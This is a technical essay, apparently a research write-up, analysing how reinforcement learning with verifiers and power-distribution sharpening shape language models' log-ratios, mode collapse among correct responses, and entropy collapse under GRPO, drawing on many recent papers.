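On mathematics benchmarks, responses to which a good base model assigns high probability tend to be correct. Tomihari and Sato tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems. Accuracy was 50.8% with ordinary sampling and 71.4% with approximate sampling from the power distribution with α = 4. In a randomly initialised control model, responses also became more likely under the model's own distribution, but accuracy stayed at zero.

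*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which introduced this use of the power distribution, reports single-attempt accuracy that matches or sometimes exceeds that of a leading reinforcement-learning method. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that its method matches or beats GRPO in several settings on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks.

One can also train a model to imitate these sampling methods. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned the same base model on power-distribution samples for 500 training problems, without checking any answers, and the fine-tuned model scored 64.3% with ordinary sampling. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model, to match the power distribution. The adapter even raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

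So suppose someone finds that a trained model's log-ratios tend to be higher on correct solutions than on wrong ones. It would be tempting to conclude that the log-ratio retains the verifier's reward. But on problems where correct responses are the likelier ones, a sharpened model would show the same pattern without ever having met a verifier. The informative cases are those where the base model prefers a wrong response, because there a verifier and sharpening push in opposite directions. Such problems exist even on a benchmark where sharpening helps overall. Xiao and colleagues tried powers from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 problems, and the best single power still fell 13 points short, on average, of choosing the best power for each problem. (Picking the highest of five noisy scores per problem inflates that figure somewhat.)

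Reinforcement learning on a model's own judgements raises the same difficulty. One popular method samples many responses, treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards the responses that agree with it. If B, C and D all reach the same final answer, that answer has 60% of the probability and is the most common. The rewards and log-ratios are then the same as with the verifier. If the 60% had instead belonged to responses sharing a wrong answer, those responses would also have had a log-ratio of 0.51 as the penalty approached zero, so we can't tell from the log-ratios whether the rewarded answer is correct.

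*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method together with several that reward confidence directly, and concludes that all of them converge towards sharpening the initial distribution. In the paper's experiments, performance consistently rose at first and then fell.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) attributes the fall in performance to wrong majority votes. It compares GRPO training on true labels, on majority-vote labels, and on majority-vote labels with the wrong ones masked out. The model trained on unmasked votes improved and then deteriorated rapidly, and its votes had been getting less accurate before the decline. Masking the wrong votes kept performance stable.

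### Why the correlation changes sign

Among the responses to one prompt, sharpening gives the highest log-ratio to the one with the highest base probability. The relationship reverses across prompts, where a collapsed policy's log-ratio is higher when its output has a lower base probability.

Within a prompt, the sum over responses in the formula for the power distribution is constant, so the log-ratio rises by α − 1 for every nat of log π0. The sum differs between prompts. When α is large, the most likely response y* dominates the sum, so its log, which is subtracted in the log-ratio, is close to α log π0(y*). The log-ratio of y* is then about (α − 1) log π0(y*) − α log π0(y*) = −log π0(y*), so across prompts it falls by about one nat for every nat that log π0(y*) rises.

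For another prompt, the base model might give two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At high power, the sharpened model always writes A for the example prompt, with a log-ratio of 0.92, and the 0.9 response for this one, with a log-ratio of 0.11. Each favourite has the highest log-ratio within its own prompt, but the less probable favourite has the higher log-ratio of the two. Pooling a collapsed policy's outputs over many prompts would therefore show log-ratios rising with base surprisal. Scoring many candidate responses to each prompt could show the opposite trend for the same pair of models.

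### The same split for single tokens

The filtered base distribution also has a simple form at each token. As before, s′ is the partial response s with one more token t, and p(s) is the base model's chance of success from s. The filtered probability of t is the base model's probability of t given that the response turns out to be correct. By Bayes' rule, this is

π(t | s) = π0(t | s) × p(s′) / p(s),

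so the token's log-ratio is log p(s′) − log p(s). It measures how much the token changes the base model's chance of success, and the base probability of the token drops out. This is the β → 0 limit of the earlier formula with V(s). A token that raises the chance from 0.25 to 0.5 now has a log-ratio of 0.69, compared with 0.48 at β = 0.5, and one that cuts it to 0.05 has −1.61 instead of −0.68.

Suppose the base model's next word is "so" with probability 0.6, "hence" with probability 0.3 or "suppose" with probability 0.1. It reaches a correct answer half the time after "so" or "hence" and 80% of the time after "suppose". Its chance of success before choosing a word is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53.

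| Token | Base probability | Later success | Log-ratio in the filtered base distribution | Log-ratio if the policy always picks this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.06 | 0.51 |
| hence | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.06 | 1.20 |
| suppose | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 2.30 |

In the filtered base distribution, "so" and "hence" both have a log-ratio of −0.06, because they are equally good and both slightly worse than the average choice. If the policy collapses onto "so", that word's log-ratio rises to 0.51. This is the sum of −0.06 from the change in the chance of success and 0.57 from the token's own choice term, which is the surprisal of "so" under the filtered base distribution. If the policy had collapsed onto "hence" instead, that word's log-ratio would have been 1.20, even though the two words are equally good.

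Along a correct response, the chance of success rises from p to 1, so the filtered log-ratios of its tokens add up to −log p. For the 2,000-token solution with p = 0.25, they sum to 1.39 nats, or an average of 0.0007 per token. Individual tokens can have much larger log-ratios, positive or negative, as long as these nearly cancel. For a policy that always writes that solution, the log-ratio averages 0.3 nats per token. A step that lifts the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.5 has a filtered log-ratio of 2.30, which would stand out clearly in the filtered base distribution. In the collapsed policy, any token with a base probability of 0.1 also has a log-ratio of 2.30, even if it merely replaces a common phrase with a rarer one.

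Sharpening without a verifier also produces large token log-ratios, and not always on the likeliest token. Tomihari and Sato show that a token's probability under the power distribution depends on both its base probability and how concentrated the base model's continuations are after it. In a modified version of the example, ten equally likely continuations follow "so", while "hence" and "suppose" each have only one. At α = 4, the probability of "hence" rises from 0.3 to 0.97, a log-ratio of 1.18, while the log-ratio of "so" falls to −3.65. "Hence" gains because the base model puts all the probability after it on one continuation. Raising each token's probability to the fourth power separately would have increased the probability of "so" instead. If the one continuation of "hence" ends in a wrong answer, the only token with a positive log-ratio is one that reduces the chance of success to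 zero.

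## Which correct response does training settle on?

The verifier gives B, C and D the same score, so without a reference penalty, the training dynamics determine which of them a collapsed policy writes, and therefore the size of the choice term in its log-ratio.

In the simplest model of those dynamics, training always settles on the correct response that was most probable under the base model. Published analyses reach different conclusions about whether this holds for GRPO, mostly because they model a training update differently.

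### The expected update

Suppose the policy is a table with one logit z(y) for each response, so that π(y) is exp(z(y)) divided by the sum of these terms over all responses. Let P be the policy's current accuracy, which is also the objective when β = 0. Raising z(y) slightly increases π(y) at a rate of π(y)(1 − π(y)) and reduces the probability of any other response x at a rate of π(y)π(x). Adding up the effects on the correct responses gives

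∂P/∂z(y) = π(y) (r(y) − P).

A gradient step therefore raises the logit of a correct response in proportion to π(y)(1 − P) and lowers the logit of a wrong one in proportion to π(y)P. The log-odds of two correct responses, log(π(a)/π(b)), equal z(a) − z(b), so

change in the log-odds of a over b ∝ (π(a) − π(b)) (1 − P).

Training increases the odds of the likelier correct response relative to the less likely one, although both earn the same reward. The odds change more slowly as accuracy approaches one, because there is less reward left to gain, and they stop changing at perfect accuracy.

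GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is √(P(1 − P)) for a large group. This turns the factor 1 − P into √((1 − P)/P). At 99% accuracy, the factor is then 0.10 instead of 0.01. The division scales the updates for all responses to a prompt equally, so it changes how fast the policy moves but not its path.

If the logits start at log π0, training settles on B in the four-response example. For every correct response, exp(−z) falls at the same rate, (1 − P)/Σ exp(z). It starts at 3.3 for B, 5 for C and 10 for D, so it reaches zero first for B, and at that point the odds of B over C and D are infinite. The table shows the example along this path.

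| Accuracy | B's share of correct responses | C's share | D's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (base model) | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 58.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% |
| 99% | 74.5% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| 99.9% | 88.4% | 9.1% | 2.5% |

Concentration lags well behind accuracy. Under the plain gradient, reaching 99% takes roughly eight times as long as reaching 90%, and reaching 99.9% takes eight times as long again.

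Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that the log-odds of any outcome a over another outcome b change by π(a) times a's advantage minus π(b) times b's. They conclude that the odds grow exponentially and that collapse is inevitable. With a 0/1 verifier, the odds grow much more slowly because the advantage of every correct response shrinks as accuracy rises. In the example, the odds of B over C eventually grow like the square root of training time. Collapse is also not inevitable with a reference penalty, because the penalised optimum keeps the base model's odds between correct responses.

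### Sampling noise

GRPO estimates the gradient from a small group of responses, often 8 or 16. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the logit of each correct response rises by its advantage times the number of times it appeared. B appears more often than C on average, but C appears more often in about a quarter of groups of eight sampled from the base model. A few such groups early in training could make C more likely than B, and the expected update would then favour C.

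*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested this on a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. The policy was trained with GRPO for 300 steps, with five random seeds from each of three starting points. When the three correct outputs started at odds of 4:2:1, all five runs concentrated on the one that was most likely at the start. The same happened at 1.5:1.2:1. Entropy within the correct set ended at about 16% of its maximum in the first case and 32% in the second. From equal odds, every run still collapsed onto one correct output, but which one depended on the seed. One output came to dominate in three runs, and the other two in one run each.

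So in these runs, training settled on the correct response that the base model gave the highest probability, even when its lead was modest. The outcome was random only when the base model gave the correct responses equal probability. Five runs are too few to rule out occasional exceptions.

Lochab and colleagues liken the process to a Pólya urn. One draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so colours drawn early become easier to draw later. The analogy captures the role of luck but not the favourite's systematic advantage. In the classical urn, each colour's expected share never changes, and the actual shares settle at a random mixture instead of one colour taking over.

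A draw from the urn adds one ball, whereas a softmax update multiplies a response's weight. If 30 of the urn's 100 balls are red, a draw has a 30% chance of adding a red ball, which would increase the number of reds by a thirtieth. The expected growth is therefore 1%, the same as for every other colour. Under GRPO, each appearance of a correct response multiplies its weight by the same factor, whichever correct response it is, so the one that appears more often grows faster in proportion.

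### Why the published accounts disagree

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach a different conclusion about GRPO. They compare it with STaR, in which a model fine-tunes on its own correct solutions, and with DPO, the preference-training method of Rafailov and colleagues. In their analysis, STaR concentrates probability on one correct response, GRPO preserves the relative probabilities of correct responses apart from random drift, and DPO makes all correct responses equally likely.

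| Account | Assumed update | Odds between two correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gai and colleagues, reinforcement bias | Penalised optimum, all correct responses known | Unchanged |
| Gai and colleagues, selection bias | Penalised optimum, only sampled responses known | Tend to favour the likelier one |
| Sinha and colleagues; Lochab and colleagues | Softmax gradient without a penalty | Likelier one gains |
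| Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, STaR | Replicator, score equal to share of correct responses | Likelier one gains |
| Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, GRPO | Replicator, same score for all correct responses | Unchanged on average, with random drift |
| Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, DPO | Replicator, score falls as probability rises | Move towards 1:1 |

In the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, each response has a score, and its probability grows at a percentage rate equal to its score minus the average score. The log-odds of two responses therefore change by the difference between their scores, which is zero for two correct responses under GRPO. The softmax gradient also multiplies each response's update by how often that response appears. The replicator equation removes that factor, much as the urn does.

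For STaR, however, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar reintroduce the dependence on frequency by using each response's frequency as its score. If we apply the softmax gradient to both methods, the log-odds change in proportion to (π(a) − π(b))(1 − P)/P under STaR and (π(a) − π(b))√((1 − P)/P) under GRPO. Both favour the likelier response, and in expectation both follow the path in the table above. The contrast between winner-takes-all and preserved proportions therefore comes from how the algorithms were modelled, not the algorithms themselves. Real training updates shared weights with an adaptive optimiser, so it fits neither model exactly, but it doesn't normally correct for frequency as the replicator equation does.

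The abstract of Sinha and colleagues' paper states the replicator rule, that log-odds change linearly with the difference in reward. Under that rule, the log-odds between equally rewarded outcomes would stay the same, but under the paper's theorem, the outcomes' probabilities diverge.

The two models are hard to tell apart when accuracy is nearly perfect, because the favourite's softmax advantage almost vanishes, leaving mostly noise. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated 12 responses, eight of them correct and grouped into three strategies, for 5,000 steps with five seeds. STaR collapsed almost immediately. GRPO took a median of about 4,700 steps to settle on one response with batches of 16, and it had not settled by the end with batches of 64. Collapse was faster with smaller batches, as expected if noise drives it. But the replicator rule listed for GRPO contains no sampled quantity,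 so it couldn't drift by itself. The noise may come from the paper's second implementation, which updates softmax logits from sampled groups and so also includes the favourite's advantage.

The equalising effect of DPO also depends on the simulation's assumption that a correct response's score is minus the log of its current probability, with no reference to the base model. Standard DPO measures preferences by log-ratios to the base model. If it treated two correct responses as a tie, it would push their log-ratios together, which would restore the base model's odds between them instead of making the odds equal.

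The reinforcement bias that Gai and colleagues describe is a property of the penalised optimum, so it does not change the odds between correct responses. Their measure of diversity depends only on how probability is divided among the correct responses, so the bias does not reduce diversity by that measure.

Their selection bias can change the odds, because only the correct responses that were sampled receive the reward. Eight samples from the base model would include B 94% of the time, C 83% and D 57%, so D is the most likely to go unrewarded. This assumes that one batch fixes the rewards permanently. GRPO draws new samples at every step, so D can still be sampled later, though less and less often as its probability falls.

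### From whole responses to tokens

A table with one entry per response works for a toy problem with 20 outputs. With 2,000-token solutions, a group would never contain the same solution twice, and the difference between two probabilities near e⁻⁶⁰⁰ causes no noticeable drift. Lochab and colleagues therefore let each entry in their theory represent a cluster of solutions that use the same strategy.

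In a grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, two end points gave the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO found both early in training but still ended with nearly all its samples at the first, despite an entropy bonus. By analogy, when a language model's correct responses cluster into strategies, training would favour the strategy with the most total probability, which needn't contain the single likeliest response.

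We can instead give each partial response s its own table of next-token logits. The expected change in a token's logit is then proportional to

(chance of reaching s) × π(t | s) × (change in the policy's chance of success from adding t).

If several phrasings lead to success equally often, the last factor is zero for all of them. The base model's most likely wording then has no advantage at first, and only noise changes the odds. When tokens do affect success, the more likely of two equally helpful tokens becomes even more likely relative to the other.

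The wording that the policy favours may later gain a real advantage. If the policy writes "so" more often than "hence", it is trained more on finishing solutions that begin with "so", and its success rate after "so" rises faster. In a neural network, training on solutions that begin with one word probably also improves those that begin with the other, which would weaken this effect.

Experiments show carry-over between prompts, which none of these tables can represent. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on mathematics problems. They counted the distinct final answers sampled over the whole of training and compared this with the count from an equal number of base-model samples. Training produced fewer distinct answers even on problems the model had not yet solved. Because such problems produce no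 reward differences, and so no policy gradient of their own, Song and colleagues concluded that lost diversity transfers from solved problems to unsolved ones. Their count treats all correct solutions with the same answer as one, so we can't tell from it which of those solutions survive.

### Do the remedies keep several correct responses alive?

Each of the four theoretical papers proposes a remedy, and the comparisons with GRPO are the best evidence of what GRPO loses.

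Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, which cancels the effect of frequency. They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many valid answers, all of them known. After GRPO, samples from the model covered 16% of the valid answers in causal inference, 32% in three-dimensional reconstruction and 9.5% in a Boolean genetics task. With the correction, coverage rose to 44%, 90% and 61%, averaged over five seeds. This is the most direct evidence that a remedy preserves several correct answers. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so we don't know how much coverage GRPO had removed. If the final answer counts as the outcome, the correction couldn't favour one correct solution over another on a mathematics problem with one right answer.

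Lochab and colleagues try to make all correct responses equally likely. Their method keeps the total advantage of the correct responses in a group but gives more of it to the less likely ones. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 competition problems, with β = 0. Average pass@64 over five benchmarks was 78.3% for the smallest model, compared with 74.8% under GRPO. For the other two, it rose from 79.7% to 83.3% and from 68.4% to 73.2%. Single-attempt accuracy fell by two points for the smallest model and barely changed for the others.

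They also measured diversity among correct solutions as the share of a solution's mathematical expressions that don't appear in other correct solutions to the same problem. The average rose from 0.182 to 0.215, so variety increased, but most expressions still recur. One reason may be that the weights are inversely proportional to the probability of the whole response. If two long solutions differ by 20 nats in log-probability, the extra weight goes almost entirely to the less likely one. The method therefore mostly boosts one response per group, and that response may be improbable only because it is long.

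Gai and colleagues' method, differential smoothing, subtracts a multiple of a response's log-probability from its advantage if the response is correct and adds a multiple if it is wrong. Compared with GRPO, it raised single-attempt accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points.

GRPO was 9.5 points ahead of the base model at one attempt, 0.7 ahead at 2,048 attempts and 3.8 behind at 8,192. Differential smoothing was still 1.6 points ahead at 8,192. GRPO had evidently lost some correct responses that the base model produces only once in thousands of attempts. But every correct response to such hard problems is rare, so the loss doesn't show that a common correct response displaced an uncommon one.

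Whether variety is worth preserving depends on the task. Gai and colleagues counted an average of 1.5 distinct correct solutions per problem in a set of logic puzzles, 3.7 in mathematics and 15.7 in Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. An ordinary entropy bonus, which also rewards variety among wrong responses, lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on the logic puzzles and 6.0% in mathematics, but raised it by 3.4% in Countdown.

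Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add an entropy bonus and a penalty for concentrating on similar correct responses. All three strategies survived across a broad range of settings, and different seeds ended at nearly the same distribution. But they tested this only in the 12-response simulation, and the entropy bonus alone also kept all three strategies.

The log-ratio can reflect base surprisal even when the policy still spreads probability over many correct responses. If the policy gives B, C and D a third each, as Lochab and colleagues intend, their log-ratios are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.20, which differ by the same amounts as their base surprisals. With differential smoothing in its theoretical form, which uses the base model's log-probability and a reference penalty, the log-ratio of a correct response is a constant plus γ/β times its base surprisal, where γ is the strength of the bonus for responses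 that are improbable under the base model. Here the log-ratio reflects the reward correctly, because the bonus is part of the reward.

### Favourite or accident

If training always settles on the correct response that is most likely under the base model, the choice term is as small as it can be for a policy that always writes one correct response. In the example, it is 0.69 nats in every training run. If training doesn't favour that response and noise decides the outcome, as in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model of GRPO, training settles on each response with a probability equal to its initial share of the correct responses. The choice term then averages 1.01 nats, the entropy of the filtered base distribution, but a single run gives 0.69 for B, 1.10 for C or 1.79 for D, so part of the log-ratio depends on the random seed.

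In a long solution, such accidents largely average out in the total. Suppose a solution contains 1,000 places where the base model chooses between two equivalent phrasings with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A policy that always picks the likelier phrasing has 357 nats of surprisal from these choices. If noise settles each choice independently with the base model's probabilities, the expected total is 611 nats, with a standard deviation of only about 12 between seeds. Two runs would then have nearly the same total log-ratio despite choosing different phrasings in about 42% of the places. Agreement between the totals therefore wouldn't show that the log-ratios of individual tokens are meaningful.

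Comparing seeds token by token would distinguish the two cases, but none of these papers does this for a language model. Sinha and colleagues repeated the HypoSpace training with five seeds and found almost identical coverage, which shows that the number of surviving answers is stable but not that the same answers survive. The evidence that training settles on the correct response most probable under the base model comes from the derivation and the small simulations. The language-model results are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with the surviving response being random.

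## Do real reasoning models come close to this limit?

The log-ratio equals the base surprisal exactly only if the policy is deterministic, whichever correct response training favours. Most published runs move towards that limit, but some end much closer to it than others, and a small change to the training algorithm can make the policy move away from it instead.

### How far entropy falls

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven open models from four families, using GRPO and two related algorithms without a reference penalty. Entropy fell in every family. It dropped by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and then kept falling towards zero.

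Other groups see the same early drop. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its entropy started at about 0.25 nats per token, fell sharply in the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), the entropy of a small Gemma model trained to write database queries fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) logged a slower decline, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, in an agent that uses a search engine.

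*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the widest comparison, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained in nineteen ways. The model's entropy was about 0.37 before training and ranged from 0.015 to 0.88 afterward. The table also includes a GRPO run on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from *ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026).

| Run | Entropy at start | Entropy later | Share remaining |
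|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.366 | 0.018 | 5% |
| Park and colleagues, GRPO, 580 steps | 0.605 | 0.041 | 7% |
| *ReToolSQL*, no penalty, 40 steps | 0.40 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Jin and colleagues, GRPO, one update per batch | 0.366 | 0.118 | 32% |
| Verma, search agent, 250 steps | 0.188 | 0.070 | 37% |
| Jin and colleagues, GRPO with a raised clipping bound | 0.366 | 0.539 | 147% |

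### Does a model pay for accuracy with entropy?

In the runs of Cui and colleagues, performance rose as entropy fell. By the time entropy had dropped 73%, the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. The paper fits the relation with

R = −a e^H + b,

where R is performance on validation problems, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Performance then has a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy runs out.

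At these entropies the exponential is nearly a straight line. For a model that starts at 0.37 nats, the formula predicts that a 73% fall in entropy brings 77% of the available gain, close to the reported figure. But entropy and performance both change during training, so they could follow such a curve even if neither caused the other.

The remedies that Cui and colleagues propose also produce results that don't fit the curve. One, KL-Cov, restrains updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for an open-source implementation, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than the baseline's plateau. With Qwen2.5-32B, KL-Cov averaged 52.2% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.8% for GRPO. If a and b were the same for every method, KL-Cov's higher entropy should have led to a lower score.

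Jin and colleagues find little sign of a general trade-off. If accuracy always rose as entropy fell, the rank correlation between the two would be −1. On five mathematics benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and single-attempt accuracy ranged from −0.15 to +0.42. It was −0.89 on a programming benchmark and +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

The final scores support the same conclusion. Across the nineteen runs, entropy varied by a factor of sixty, but average single-attempt accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. A run that used an adaptive entropy bonus to keep entropy near its starting value scored 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO with the same number of updates. Two models can therefore be about equally accurate even if the log-ratio is close to base surprisal in one and far from it in the other.

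### Why the fall happens

As *STARE* showed, raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's surprisal is below average. Adding up this effect over all the candidates at one position gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(a), Δz(a) ),

where Δz(a) is the change in the logit of token a, and the covariance is over tokens sampled from the policy. *CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out the derivation. Under the ordinary policy gradient, Δz(a) is the learning rate times π(a)Â(a), where Â(a) is the token's advantage.

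Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and succeeds 60% of the time after the first and 50% after the second. Its average success rate is 58%, so the advantages are +0.02 and −0.08. Multiplying each advantage by its token's probability gives pushes of +0.016 and −0.016. The more likely token gains probability, so entropy falls. If the success rates were swapped, the pushes would change sign and entropy would rise by the same amount.

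Entropy therefore falls when the tokens the policy already favours tend to be better. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance during training and found that it stayed positive, which explains the steady decline in entropy. A positive covariance is close to the condition under which sharpening a base model improves its accuracy without a verifier.

Xu and colleagues examine the contribution of each sampled token. They use a formula from Hao and colleagues, in which a token's contribution is proportional to

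−Â(a) (1 − π(a))² ( log π(a) + H ).

Tokens that lowered entropy outweighed those that raised it, especially in the first 50 steps, and the net change later approached zero. The squared factor helps explain this slowdown. It is 0.25 for a token with probability 0.5 but 0.0001 for one with probability 0.99, so a nearly certain choice hardly changes. Like the earlier derivations, both formulas treat the logits at each position as independent.

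Entropy also depends on the sign of the advantage. Most sampled tokens already had high probability under the policy, so rewarding them concentrates the distribution and penalising them tends to spread it out. When Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, entropy ended at 0.015, the lowest of all their runs. Training only on tokens with advantages of zero or less gave the highest, 0.88. Randomly ignoring a small share of the positive-advantage tokens raised the final entropy from 0.018 to 0.058.

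The same paper finds that collapse makes a model's confidence less informative. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses a higher average log-probability per token than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them. Adding a term that pushed entropy down made the model more overconfident, while an entropy bonus reduced the overconfidence.

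If the trained policy is almost as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, subtracting its own surprisal from the base model's does little to separate wrong responses from correct ones. If the policy's wrong responses also have higher surprisal under the base model than its correct ones, the wrong responses will tend to have the higher log-ratio per token. Jin and colleagues compared each model's probabilities on its own responses, so their data do not show whether this happens.

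### Clipping, repeated updates and data

Clipping, GRPO's limit on the gain from each update, has a large effect on entropy because it restricts rare tokens but not very likely ones. With the usual upper bound of 20%, GRPO stops pushing up a rewarded token once its probability has risen by a fifth since the policy generated the batch. A token at 0.01 therefore reaches the bound at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it.

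*DAPO* raised the upper bound from 20% to 28%. Ten rises of 28% multiply a probability by about 12, compared with about 6 for ten rises of 20%. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this change alone raised the final entropy from 0.018 to 0.539. Their run with the whole *DAPO* recipe ended at 0.479, also above the starting value, although that recipe has no reference penalty.

The lower bound works in the opposite direction, stopping an update from reducing a penalised token's probability too far. When Jin and colleagues loosened it from 20% to 28%, entropy ended slightly lower, at 0.016. When they tightened it to 12%, entropy ended at 0.047. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues find that most updates blocked by the upper bound would have raised entropy, while most blocked by the lower bound would have reduced it.

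When the upper and lower clipping bounds are equal, the upper one has the stronger effect on entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that symmetric clipping reduces entropy even if the rewards are random, and that a reference penalty doesn't remove this bias. So a policy can become more deterministic, and its log-ratio can move closer to base surprisal, without the policy learning anything from a verifier.

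Accuracy can also change under random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the best of 32 runs raised the accuracy of a checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open model, from 20.5% to 68.5% on arithmetic problems. The training prompts contained a mathematics instruction followed by random tokens instead of a question, and the rewards contained no information about correctness.

Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, because the policy has not yet changed. It matters when the algorithm splits a batch into several updates, because the later ones use responses from a slightly older policy. Jin and colleagues tried one, two and four updates per batch with the default bounds, and entropy ended at 0.118, 0.023 and 0.018 respectively. With the raised upper bound, entropy was already rising, and extra updates made it rise faster.

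Xu and colleagues saw almost no difference between one update per batch and eight, and both runs collapsed. Learning rates may explain why this disagrees with the results of Jin and colleagues, who kept the rate fixed, so more updates also meant more total movement. Xu and colleagues list a rate 2.83 times higher for their single-update methods, which would partly make up for the fewer updates. Reusing old responses may therefore matter less in itself than the results of Jin and colleagues suggest.

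Jin and colleagues found that entropy ended lower when they trained on fewer problems, and usually lower still when they chose similar problems instead of the same number at random. Accuracy suffered much less, and a model trained on 616 similar problems performed about as well as one trained on roughly 17,000.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, studied an extreme case, an agent that operates simulated applications and trains on the same 90 tasks at each of 90 steps. Without a reference penalty, the agent's entropy collapsed after about step 70, reaching 0.038. With a penalty of β = 0.0001, entropy was 0.217 and performance on held-out tasks was 87.3%, compared with 81.6% without the penalty. Pu and colleagues suggest that recipes like *DAPO* can omit the penalty because they have many fresh problems.

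But the penalty doesn't always prevent entropy collapse. Park and colleagues used β = 0.001, ten times as strong, and the entropy of their GRPO run still fell to 0.041. The tasks, models and training lengths differ, so the two results don't conflict, but β alone isn't enough to tell whether a policy has collapsed.

Training can also keep entropy up without a reference penalty or an entropy bonus. Xu and colleagues do this by sorting the tokens in each batch by whether their updates would raise or lower entropy. They scale the updates that raise it by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, choosing λ so that the predicted changes cancel. If the decreases add up to three times the increases, λ is 0.5. Entropy was more stable with this method than with the others they compared. Trying to keep entropy up can instead raise it too far. Verma's second and third attempts to fix the search agent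 ended in an entropy explosion, and in the fourth, raising the upper clipping bound was not enough by itself.

### Certain about each token, uncertain about the response

A policy that averages 0.07 nats of entropy per token has 70 nats over 1,000 tokens, as much as a uniform choice among e⁷⁰, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, responses. It still looks almost deterministic at the token level, since a choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.07 nats when their probabilities are 98.7% and 1.3%.

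The uncertainty need not be spread evenly. Suppose a policy is certain at 900 of the 1,000 positions and evenly split between two tokens at the other 100. Its total entropy is 69 nats, and it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible responses, about half as many. At the 900 positions the log-ratio is exactly the base surprisal. At each of the other 100 it is 0.69 nats lower. (Where such positions occur in real responses is a matter for token-by-token comparisons.)

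The lowest entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiments was 0.0146 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, that adds up to 14.6 nats, the same entropy as a uniform choice among about two million responses. For the total to be one nat, the average would have to be 0.001 nats per token, about a fifteenth of that lowest value. A policy that always writes response B, as in the earlier examples, is therefore much more extreme than anything in the table.

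A policy can be nearly deterministic on some prompts without this showing in the average. Jin and colleagues report that entropy falls more on prompts from the training domain than on others. Park and colleagues measured repetition by comparing the first 300 characters of 16 responses to the same prompt. Almost all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's openings were distinct at the start of training, but only 66% were after 580 steps of GRPO.

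For one geometry problem in the training set, about the median of a triangle, all eight sampled solutions applied the same theorem in one of three nearly identical wordings. On a harder problem from AIME 2025, all eight attempts used the same strategy, but four failed, with several different final answers among them, so the policy had not converged on a single response. Most correct solutions to a given problem could therefore share a strategy while still varying in wording, and so in base surprisal.

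### How large is the error?

The relative error of the approximation is the policy's entropy divided by its cross-entropy with the base model. This cross-entropy is the policy's entropy plus its KL divergence from the base model. Entropy and KL divergence measured on the same responses would therefore give the error directly, but none of the runs above provides a usable pair.

Park and colleagues appear to provide the data needed to check this, because they list entropy and KL values side by side. However, the KL values are probably noisy estimates of the divergence between the policy and the slightly older copy that wrote the responses, rather than divergence from the base model. The listed KL is already above zero at step 0, when the policy and the base model are the same, and it shows no clear trend while entropy falls by 93%. The paper also describes the values as absolute, which would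 be unnecessary for a true KL divergence because it is never negative. At the last step, entropy is 0.041 and the listed KL is 0.00003. If that KL did measure divergence from the base model, entropy would make up 99.9% of the cross-entropy, and the approximation would fail.

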